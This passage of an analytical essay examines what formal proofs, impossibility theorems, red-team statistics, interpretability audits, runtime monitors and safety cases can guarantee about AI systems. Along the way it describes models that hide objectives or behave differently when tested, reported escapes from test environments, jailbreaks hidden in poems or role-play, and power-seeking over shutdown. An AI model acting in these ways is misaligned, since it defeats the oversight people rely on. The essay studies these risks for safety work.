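- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist.
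- Otherwise, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed. If one of them succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- The design must be public before the attempts, and must allow at least a thousand different keys.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds, ignoring ties, Hatfield-Dodds needs to be at least 91% sure of winning to break even. Goldhaber needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance doesn't mean he expected to win.

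A lock is a fair test because few physical objects would be more favourable. People design it, it has few parts, and it requires no model of biology or society. Even so, problems with the specification arose immediately. Someone advised defining "picking" in advance to exclude cases such as a robot arm taking the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another participant replied that finding the right definition is a large part of what the project is meant to test. The result will be informative mainly if somebody builds the lock, because Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries, and that would show a lack of interest as much as a lack of feasibility.

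### How anyone would know that a model is sound

Ammann's reply to Dickson succeeds if engineers can find models that are sound and still tight enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that they can "risible". No general argument settles this disagreement, because the answer depends on what evidence people could have that nothing is missing from a particular model.

One possible source is physics. Dickson says that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro disagrees, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known theories fully describe everything in ordinary experience. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite Carroll, and would derive their strongest world models from those theories. Even if Carroll is right, proving something about a heater takes more than knowing the laws. In the discussion of Dickson's objections, one participant pointed out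 that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and choose them by experiment. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Each approximation would need a proven limit on its error, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computations to be immense.

The usual alternative is measurement. If the heater stays below 2 degrees a minute in 10,000 independent trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that it exceeds this rate in at most about 0.03% of later minutes, provided those minutes are similar to the ones tested. The 2024 paper criticises ordinary testing for assuming that later conditions will resemble the tests, and because an AI may behave differently when it detects a test. A world model checked by measurement also depends on later conditions resembling the tests. As with Bengio and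 colleagues' guardrail, the danger increases if an AI searches for the model's errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. But the AI would need to understand only one route that works, while a safety model has to include every such route. The AI's world model might also consist of numbers that no person could audit.

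Omohundro's approach, the last of the three, is to build things so that the model is true of them. It is the most convincing, because if a fuse limits the heater, engineers can rely on a claim about one small part instead of guessing about every possible condition. Omohundro acknowledges that although engineers have reliable formulas for how a steel beam bends, an adversary who tampers with the steel at the factory can make those formulas false. The model would then have to include the factory, and each such extension brings in more people and more of the world, where the ranges are wider and the evidence is weaker. For a lock or a network port, an engineer may be able to stop where the remaining assumptions are few and easy to test, but nobody has shown where to stop for a human body, an economy or the climate.

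## Proofs that alignment is impossible or that AI will seek power

The theorems that seem to rule out alignment guarantees, or to show that capable AI will seek power by default, are conditional too. Anyone who applies one to a deployed system faces the same questions about grounding adequacy, assumptions and implementation.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Many of the impossibility claims rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A program computes a function, which is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. A property of computable functions is trivial if all of them have it or none do. Rice's theorem, as stated in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), is that a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

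A property is decidable if a single procedure can take any program, always finish, and correctly determine whether the program's function has the property. The property "never outputs 'fire'" is non-trivial because some programs output the word on some input and others never do. It is therefore undecidable.

Fox stresses that Rice's theorem is about deciding a property for every program, not for a particular one. A proof that one program never outputs "fire" may take a single line, and the proofs about seL4 and libsignal establish non-trivial properties of particular programs without contradicting the theorem. As Omohundro argued, engineers can also restrict themselves to programs they designed to be easy to check.

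Rice's theorem limits what can be proved. If a sound proof system could settle the "fire" question for every program, a computer could decide the property by searching through all the proofs. But the theorem shows that the property is undecidable, so every sound proof system leaves the question unsettled for some programs, though a developer who happens to write one of them can rewrite it.

Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how it computes it. For example, having exactly 100 internal states is a non-trivial property, but a computer can decide whether a program has it by counting the states. Fox therefore disputes using the theorem to show that traits such as "contained" or "moral" are undecidable, since a trait may depend on things like running time. Such a trait could still be undecidable for some other reason.

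### Harm that waits for another program to stop

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always says correctly whether program R harms people when it runs on input D.
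2. For any program T and input I, write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so the new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the combined program would ever do harm. People can stay safe without knowing this, because a cautious inspector would see the harmful instruction and refuse to run the program.

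Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this kind of caution by definition, because they call a machine "containable" only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They show that no procedure can stop every harmful program without ever stopping a harmless one, which is a weaker result than their abstract's conclusion that containment is "in principle, impossible". The 2020 survey *On Controllability of AI* also treats powerful AI as uncontainable, but it describes their result as holding "only for arbitrary programs".

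They also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, which makes predicting one fixed machine as hard as predicting all programs. But a web browser also runs whatever program a page sends it, and it protects the user's files by denying the program access to them, without predicting what the program will try to do. An AI that gives people advice is harder to contain this way, because it could do harm through the people who follow the advice. The theorem does little to clarify that problem, since it represents harm as an explicit instruction in the machine's language.

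Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricted programs but reject them because, they argue, a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as its input. This argument is about usefulness and is not part of the proof. They also grant that people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

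One of their examples, the busy beaver problem, has since had more progress than they might have expected. The problem is to find which halting machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols, and no procedure solves it for every size. When they wrote, about 40 of the five-state machines were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that the five-state record from 1989 stands.

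### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check every AI for alignment. They conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture instead of trying to prove afterwards that an arbitrary model is aligned. They assume that someone has supplied a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't.

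If a model always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a computer can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and judge each output. But at 300 bits, there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, which runs the model, then the judge, and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts every final output, whatever the model does.

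The model has to halt because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly might not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also point out that a judge defined for one output of a language model gives no guarantee about an agent that produces a sequence of outputs.

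They claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but this also requires a limit on the size of the inputs. For example, a program could take an even number above 2 and do harm if the number is not the sum of two primes. The program would halt on every input, but deciding whether it would ever do harm would require settling Goldbach's conjecture. The filter avoids this difficulty because it checks one output at a time.

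Melo and colleagues concede that decidability doesn't solve alignment, and that the main practical difficulty is defining J. Their construction makes the guarantee easy to prove, but nearly all the difficulty is then in establishing grounding adequacy.

### An unsafe policy that passes every test

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) passes them all and still causes a catastrophe on an untested input. The proof picks an untested input and defines a policy that is catastrophic on that input and safe on all others. It assumes that an untested input exists, that the tests check only outputs, and that the AI system can represent such a policy.

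The same is true of pocket calculators. For any list of test sums, some program gets them all right and gets another sum wrong. People trust calculators anyway, because the existence of such a program doesn't determine how likely a manufacturer is to produce it, or how likely a user is to enter the sum it gets wrong.

Tests on inputs drawn at random from real use can put an upper limit on the second of these probabilities, as repeated trials did for the incubator's heater. Yao's bad policy would probably pass them, but if it fails on only one of 2^100 equally likely inputs, its users will almost certainly never encounter that input.

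An attacker who searches for the bad input could still find it. Yao argues that highly capable AI systems will themselves seek out such inputs, and may behave well in tests while keeping other goals. This is a serious reason to distrust random tests, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility", and at least two of them have further problems. One pillar is that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete. This means that a single bad input can prove a policy unsafe, but there is probably no fast way to confirm that every safe policy is safe. For a policy with m-bit inputs, the proof covers only error tolerances below 2^−m. Yao thinks dangerous systems will need a tolerance of about 10^−9, and claims that checking safety at this tolerance is hard for any sufficiently complex system. But the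 range of tolerances the proof covers shrinks as m grows, and it no longer includes 10^−9 once inputs are 30 bits long.

The argument also relies on the claim that robustly safe policies have "measure zero", so that randomly chosen weights would have no chance of giving one. In the proof, Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any such policy unsafe. But Yao also states that the safety margin varies continuously with the weights. If so, a network above the required margin stays above it after a small enough change. Policies that met the safety threshold were rare in Yao's own experiment, but there were about 186 among the 50,000 random policies tested (0.372%).

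In the paper's abstract, Yao describes alignment as founded on "a fundamental logical contradiction". Later, Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk, or develop new methods that make systems safe by construction.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

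- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal accepts that any two can be achieved together. The claim applies to alignment over an open-ended or unbounded range of inputs and relies on two theorems.

The first uses Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program, and the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues for ordinary neural networks. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have finite context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The remaining argument, from NP-hardness, assumes that P ≠ NP (as most computer scientists believe) and concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify.

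The second theorem is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one that differs only on inputs it didn't try. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when its input x is greater than its single parameter θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 disagree only when x is between those values, so a tester who never tries such an x can't tell them apart.

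But a tester who knows the limit can try x = 0.05, where the first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Someone who can read θ doesn't need to test anything. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof assumes the verifier can only query the system. The proof therefore doesn't cover methods that inspect a network's weights, including the verifiers that produce robustness certificates.

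Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units and tried to certify that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that bounds each layer separately succeeded on 49% of the region but was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the three-way limit, but it is better evidence that this method's bounds are loose. For a network this small, a complete verifier could probably either prove the property for the whole region or find a violation.

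Even if no procedure can have all three properties, people who want safety can give up completeness, much as a conservative specification forbids some harmless actions. Developers can then design their systems to pass the procedure. For Agarwal, the practical question is how large a set of inputs such a procedure can cover, and whether that set includes the inputs the system will encounter.

### Guardrails and incompleteness

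Guardrails are the filters and rules that decide which requests an AI system will answer. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proved that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) draws the same conclusion from Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

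By the theorem, for any proof checker there is a true statement of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt, that the checker can't verify. Suppose the checker could verify this for some x when n is a billion. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. Writing down one billion takes only about 30 bits, so the search program would be far shorter than a billion bits. Since it would output x, the verified statement would be false, so the checker can't verify any such statement.

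The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block x without verifying it. For example, if x is the word "bomb" followed by a very long string of random digits, the checker may be unable to prove that no short program outputs x, but a rule against any prompt containing "bomb" blocks it. A chatbot that answers only ten approved questions has a finite set of guardrails that no prompt gets past.

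Vassilev's second theorem is about real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Its proof has two cases, and in one of them the "truth" that the checker fails to verify is false.

Attacks on guardrails are still a real problem in practice. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a forbidden request in a poem, a role-play or pictures made of text characters. He notes that his proof gives no method for constructing attacks, and he advises defenders to keep looking for new ones, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but the record of successful attacks supports it better than the theorem does.

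### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann draws on the results of Alfonseca, Yao and Agarwal to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. Großmann grants that "narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions", and that the hardness results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. But Großmann thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, because such a guarantee has to hold in rare situations too. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises to certify any AI for any use, but not to a developer who chooses a system that is easy to check.

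Großmann also cites a 2026 result about filters by Ball and colleagues that is closer to what Vassilev wanted to show. They construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. Here too, the existence of such models doesn't mean that a given company's model is one of them.

Großmann's argument that rare failures add up over millions of uses is stronger because it concerns probabilities. Whether the total is acceptable depends on the true failure rate and the damage each failure does, both of which have to be determined by observation.

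"Not sufficient" refers to harm from systems that each meet their specification. Großmann gives the example of software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the software sends even more police, even if it never misreads its data. Policing could therefore fail the requirement of fairness even if a proof about each prediction were correct. This problem comes from what people chose to specify, and recognizing it doesn't require an undecidability theorem.

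### Counting reward functions

The theorems on power-seeking are pessimistic about what an agent would do, not about what people can prove about it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues studied agents that follow an optimal policy, one that earns the most reward possible. They defined the power of a situation as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

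Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or walk down a corridor to one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. If the reward for each of the four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1, then on average being switched off is worth 1/2 and the best of the three rooms is worth 3/4. Entering the corridor therefore gives the robot more power.

The theorem is about how many reward functions favour each choice. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the 10 goes to a room, so the optimal robot stays on. In the other 6, the robot switches itself off. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with suitable symmetries. If one choice leads to a larger set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the set available from another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward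 function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They called this a tendency of "most" reward functions.

The count depends on how the model divides up outcomes. If it distinguished three ways of being off, such as shutting down at one, two or three o'clock, there would be three outcomes on each side and the majority for staying on would disappear. Designers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling them. If a designer gives shutdown the highest reward, the optimal robot shuts down. For ordinary tasks such as delivering parcels, though, shutdown will rarely earn the most, so the theorem does support the worry about an agent that actually maximises such a reward. "Power" in this sense also includes harmless things, such as keeping several rooms within reach.

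Turner and colleagues said in the paper that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since warned more strongly against applying the theorems to trained networks. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the resulting network need not pursue reward. A count of reward functions therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce a network that seeks power. To estimate that, researchers would have to study which behaviours training reinforces and what the networks do in new situations.

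## What can be guaranteed about a deployed system

People can rarely be certain of every premise that connects a theorem to a deployed system. Simple arithmetic shows how much this doubt limits what they can claim about the system.

### Adding up the ways to fail

Suppose a theorem shows that harm has a probability of at most e as long as all of its conditions hold. Suppose also that, over the period when people will use the system:

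- the formal terms fail to capture what matters with probability at most g (grounding adequacy)
- at least one assumption is false with probability at most a (applicability of assumptions)
- the running system differs from the one in the theorem with probability at most i (implementation correctness)

Harm can happen while every condition holds, which has a probability of at most e, or after at least one condition has failed. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of a failed condition is at most g + a + i. Therefore

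P(harm) ≤ e + g + a + i

This is true even if the failures are related to one another.

If e is one in a billion, g is 2%, a is 5% and i is 1%, the bound is 8.0000001%. A perfect proof (e = 0) would lower the bound only to 8%, and a much weaker theorem (e = one in a thousand) would raise it only to 8.1%. Halving a would lower the bound from about 8% to 5.5%, so this developer should work on the assumptions rather than the proof.

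All four numbers must cover the same period. If e is one in a billion per action and the system takes ten million actions, the theorem allows a 1% chance of harm over the whole period, and the bound rises to 9%.

The 8% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower. A failed condition often does no harm. For example, if a lift with a worn brake stops slightly too high, the passengers can step over the gap. If one failure in ten led to harm, the risk would be about 0.8%. Adding the probabilities also counts overlapping failures more than once, but if the three kinds of failure were independent, the chance of at least one would still be 7.8%.

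The values of g, a and i are judgements. An engineer can count how often a type of sensor fails, but nobody has a large set of similar definitions of "harm" and a count of how many were wrong. If one careful reviewer puts g at 1% and another puts it at 20%, they will get bounds of 7% and 26% from the same theorem. Even assumptions that engineers rely on every day can be wrong. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in 2026, AI models at more than one company got out of test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

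A bad definition would also affect every copy of the system at once. If a thousand clinics use the same software, a value of 2% for g means there may be a 2% chance that all thousand have a faulty definition, not that about 20 of them do.

### What each kind of guarantee needs

The table lists several kinds of guarantee a developer can offer, roughly in order of how much has to be true of the world before people can rely on them.

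| Kind of guarantee | What it supports | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | The theorem follows from its axioms | A sound proof checker |
| Conditional guarantee | The system meets its specification if the assumptions hold | A valid proof, true assumptions and a running system that matches the model |
| Statistical bound | Failures are rarer than some rate | Many independent trials that resemble real use, and a reliable way to recognise failures |
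| Monitored guarantee | A safe fallback takes over if an assumption fails | A conditional guarantee, early detection and a fallback that works |
| Safety case | The system is acceptably safe for a given use | Evidence for every condition the argument relies on, and people able to judge it |

The order is rough because these guarantees have different requirements. For instance, a robustness certificate is a conditional guarantee that requires no trials, while a statistical bound requires thousands of trials but no model of how the system works.

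### No failures in 3,000 trials

If a system fails at a rate of p per trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If the failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be at most 5%. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of a system that passes all 3,000. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system is safe. For any large n the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The earlier figure for the incubator's heater came from the same rule.

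Such trials run the real program on the real chip, so they also cover the compilers and connecting code that proofs often leave out. But the limit on the failure rate falls slowly with more trials. A failure rate of 0.1% still allows a thousand failures in a million uses, and lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Several things can break it:

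- The trials may not be independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 880 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%.
- The trials may not resemble real use. A clean test sets no limit on failures in response to requests that the testers had almost no chance of trying.
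- The scoring may miss failures. The limit applies only to the harms that the scorer counts.
- The model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in use.

Developers also need new trials if they change the system after the test, as with the validation theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua.

Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

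Even a published count can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response from its model Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates with 95% confidence that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per response would be more useful, since a user receives one response at a time, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

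### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

Kaur also asks how far a clean test should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose a model is either risky, responding harmfully to 1% of prompts, or acceptable, doing so at half that rate. A tester runs AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, and sees no harmful responses. A risky model would have about a 0.5% chance of this result and an acceptable one about 7.4%, so the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of about 14.

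If both rates are a tenth as high, the same clean test has a 59% chance with the risky model and a 77% chance with the acceptable one. The odds then fall by a factor of only 1.3, so the tester has learned very little. To lower the odds tenfold, a tester needs:

| Harm rate of the risky model | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but much too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a system is risky when the risky rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. A company that could run and score ten million independent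 prompts would lower this threshold by a factor of 100.

Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. Both results favour the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, because a risky model would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts. At a risky rate of 0.1%, a single harmful response counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

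Skilled attackers can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by this team lowers the odds that the model is risky ninefold. If the team would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds by only a third, so knowing its success rate against risky models isn't enough to judge what a failure shows. To estimate both rates, testers need reference models already known to be risky or acceptable. They must also count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

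The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require those odds to fall a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% failure rate and 92,097 at a 0.01% rate.

### Hidden objectives and the audit gap

Larger tests don't help if a model behaves well only while people are testing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that behavioural tests can't provide it. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

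One paper examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB-53. For each document, it compared the model access needed to produce the required evidence with the access independent testers usually get. It calls the difference the "audit gap". For example, checking a claim that a model has no hidden objective may require access to its internal workings, while outside testers can usually only send it prompts and read the answers.

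Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as adequate for many other claims, such as that a model's bias stays within a given limit or that it has a particular ability. They admit that deciding what access testers should have is partly a value judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. The exact pattern in their comparison is therefore uncertain, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

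That argument is strongest when a model can tell a test from real use. If it can't, it has no way to behave well only in tests, and testing it on a large random sample of real tasks would give an upper limit on how often it does harm. Developers could therefore try to make tests harder to recognise, though they would need evidence that they had succeeded.

Seth and Sankarapu would rather look inside the model. They propose that an outside verifier repeat three checks in a secure computing environment that keeps the company's model secret:

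- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to detect a property such as deception from the model's internal activity
- activation patching, in which researchers change parts of that activity to see which parts cause a behaviour
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed examples they already knew to be deceptive, and a probe that works on those may miss a kind of deception nobody has thought to include. Seth and Sankarapu regard a version of this worry as the strongest objection to their proposal, since a check could give the same result every time without measuring what matters. To address it, they would require several methods to agree. They think verifiers could already carry out some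 of these checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet all of them on the largest models.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Developers can also design a system to stay safe even if the model has a hidden objective or one of their assumptions has failed. To do this, they need to detect problems early and have a safe way to respond.

In *ModelPlex* (2014), Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a method for checking a physical system against its model while the system runs. An engineer first proves that the modelled system is safe. ModelPlex then derives from the model a formula that is true only if the model allows the change between successive sensor readings. As long as the formula stays true, the proof covers what the system has done so far. Another formula checks each command before the machine carries it out, so an unverified neural network could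 choose the commands.

Suppose that in the model of Jackson's lift, a rising car travels between 7.9 and 8.1 inches after the motor switches off. A monitor measures the actual distance at every stop. If the brake wears slowly, the monitor takes the lift out of service when the distance reaches 8.2 inches, while the car still stops almost level with the floor. But if the brake weakens suddenly, the car may stop well above the floor, and a passenger may trip before anyone can respond. Monitoring therefore needs accurate sensors, frequent enough readings, and a safety margin large enough to cover what can go wrong between readings.

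In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-understood one takes over if the system gets close to danger. He gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

An AI system could control the incubator's heater in the same way. The samples must stay below 50 degrees and the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute, so a simple switch that checks the temperature every minute can let the AI do what it likes below 48 degrees and cut the power at 48. Nobody has to understand the AI. For this to work:

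- The switch must act while the backup can still keep the system safe. If the heater could add 5 degrees a minute, 48 would be too late.
- The backup must stay safe for as long as people need it. If the samples also had to stay above 30 degrees, cutting the power would protect them only for a while, and the backup would have to be a thermostat.
- The AI must not be able to interfere with the switch, the thermometer or the backup.

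Switching off the power is a good backup for an incubator, but many AI systems have no equivalent. An AI agent's actions have to be checked beforehand, because stopping the agent doesn't take back an email it has already sent. Checking a spending limit is easy, but nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to becoming manipulative.

Where monitoring works, it can lower the bound on harm. If an assumption has a 5% chance of failing, and the monitor and backup together fail in at most 10% of those cases, this part of the bound falls to 0.5% and the total falls from 8% to 3.5%. The 10% must be the failure rate once the assumption has failed, which may be much higher than the usual rate. For example, a power surge could damage both the heater and the thermometer. The monitor can also have bugs. Monitoring doesn't reduce g, because a monitor designed to detect the wrong kind of harm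 will miss the kind that matters.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three monitored layers for agents that use a language model, with each layer relying on the one before it. In the paper's example, a care worker asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot sets off. The second checks whether the robot is approved to operate in its surroundings, so it blocks the visit to room 15 when a clinical procedure is under way there and sets a lower speed limit in a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements as it goes.

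Bensalem and colleagues add the layers' failure probabilities, much as in the bound on harm. If each of the three layers has at least a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 97%, however their failures are related. If each works only 60% of the time, the calculation gives no useful limit. Bensalem and colleagues argue that fewer than three layers would always leave a gap, because the checks need information that becomes available at different times. This argument is convincing for a robot, but an agent that only edits documents may not need a layer for physical movement. They leave open how to estimate the probabilities from records of runs that aren't independent, and what to do as conditions drift from what the designers expected.

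### How a safety case keeps track of assumptions

Someone has to decide from the proofs, test results and judgements whether the system is safe enough, and a safety case sets out that reasoning in writing. Developers of safety-critical systems have long used safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building the most capable AI should be able to explain why they think a system's risks are acceptable, both during development and at release.

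A safety case aims to give a clear argument for a system's safety that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It doesn't have to contain a proof. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic wrote that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, and the debate safety case described earlier was also only a sketch.

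For the incubator, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The samples are safe below 50 degrees | Laboratory tests on each kind of sample | Someone wants to store a new kind |
| The heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute | 10,000 trials, and a fuse that limits the current | Someone repairs or replaces the heater |
| The incubator runs the verified program | A comparison of the installed program with the verified one | Someone updates the software |
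| The switch cuts the power at 48 degrees | A monthly test | The switch fails a test, or someone forgets to do one |

The first three rows give the reasons behind a reviewer's values of g, a and i. Another reviewer who disagrees can point to the row that seems weak and ask for better evidence. The last column matters because assumptions can stop being true after the safety case is finished. But the table leaves out anything nobody thought to include. For example, sunlight through a window might also heat the incubator, and the samples could then overheat even if every row is correct.

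OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company said developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

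The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave as intended and how they contain and monitor it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express), OpenAI recommends that developers remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own containment systems to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. It also recommends live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically.

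*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, explains that the proposal also covers who checks the safety case. Someone from another team would look for holes in it, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report, to which the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the claims. If a discovery such as a security flaw might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause every affected run would take effect.

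The dissenting report is a sensible way to catch forgotten hazards, since someone who didn't write the safety case may be more likely to think of a hazard it leaves out. The plan to pause is also useful because a safety case can stop being valid. But the leaders with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model, so the auditors' independence matters a good deal.

The September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the finished model is safe to use. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had already introduced. OpenAI also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its public release. Each move gives the model new users and more access, so the reviewers need to recheck their earlier assumptions.

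## Scope disclaimers and overclaiming

A scope disclaimer is an author's statement of what a result does not show or what it depends on. Overclaiming means concluding more than the theorem and its supporting evidence justify. A safety case lists its assumptions for its reviewers, but most readers learn about a result from a title, an abstract or a product announcement, which may omit those assumptions.

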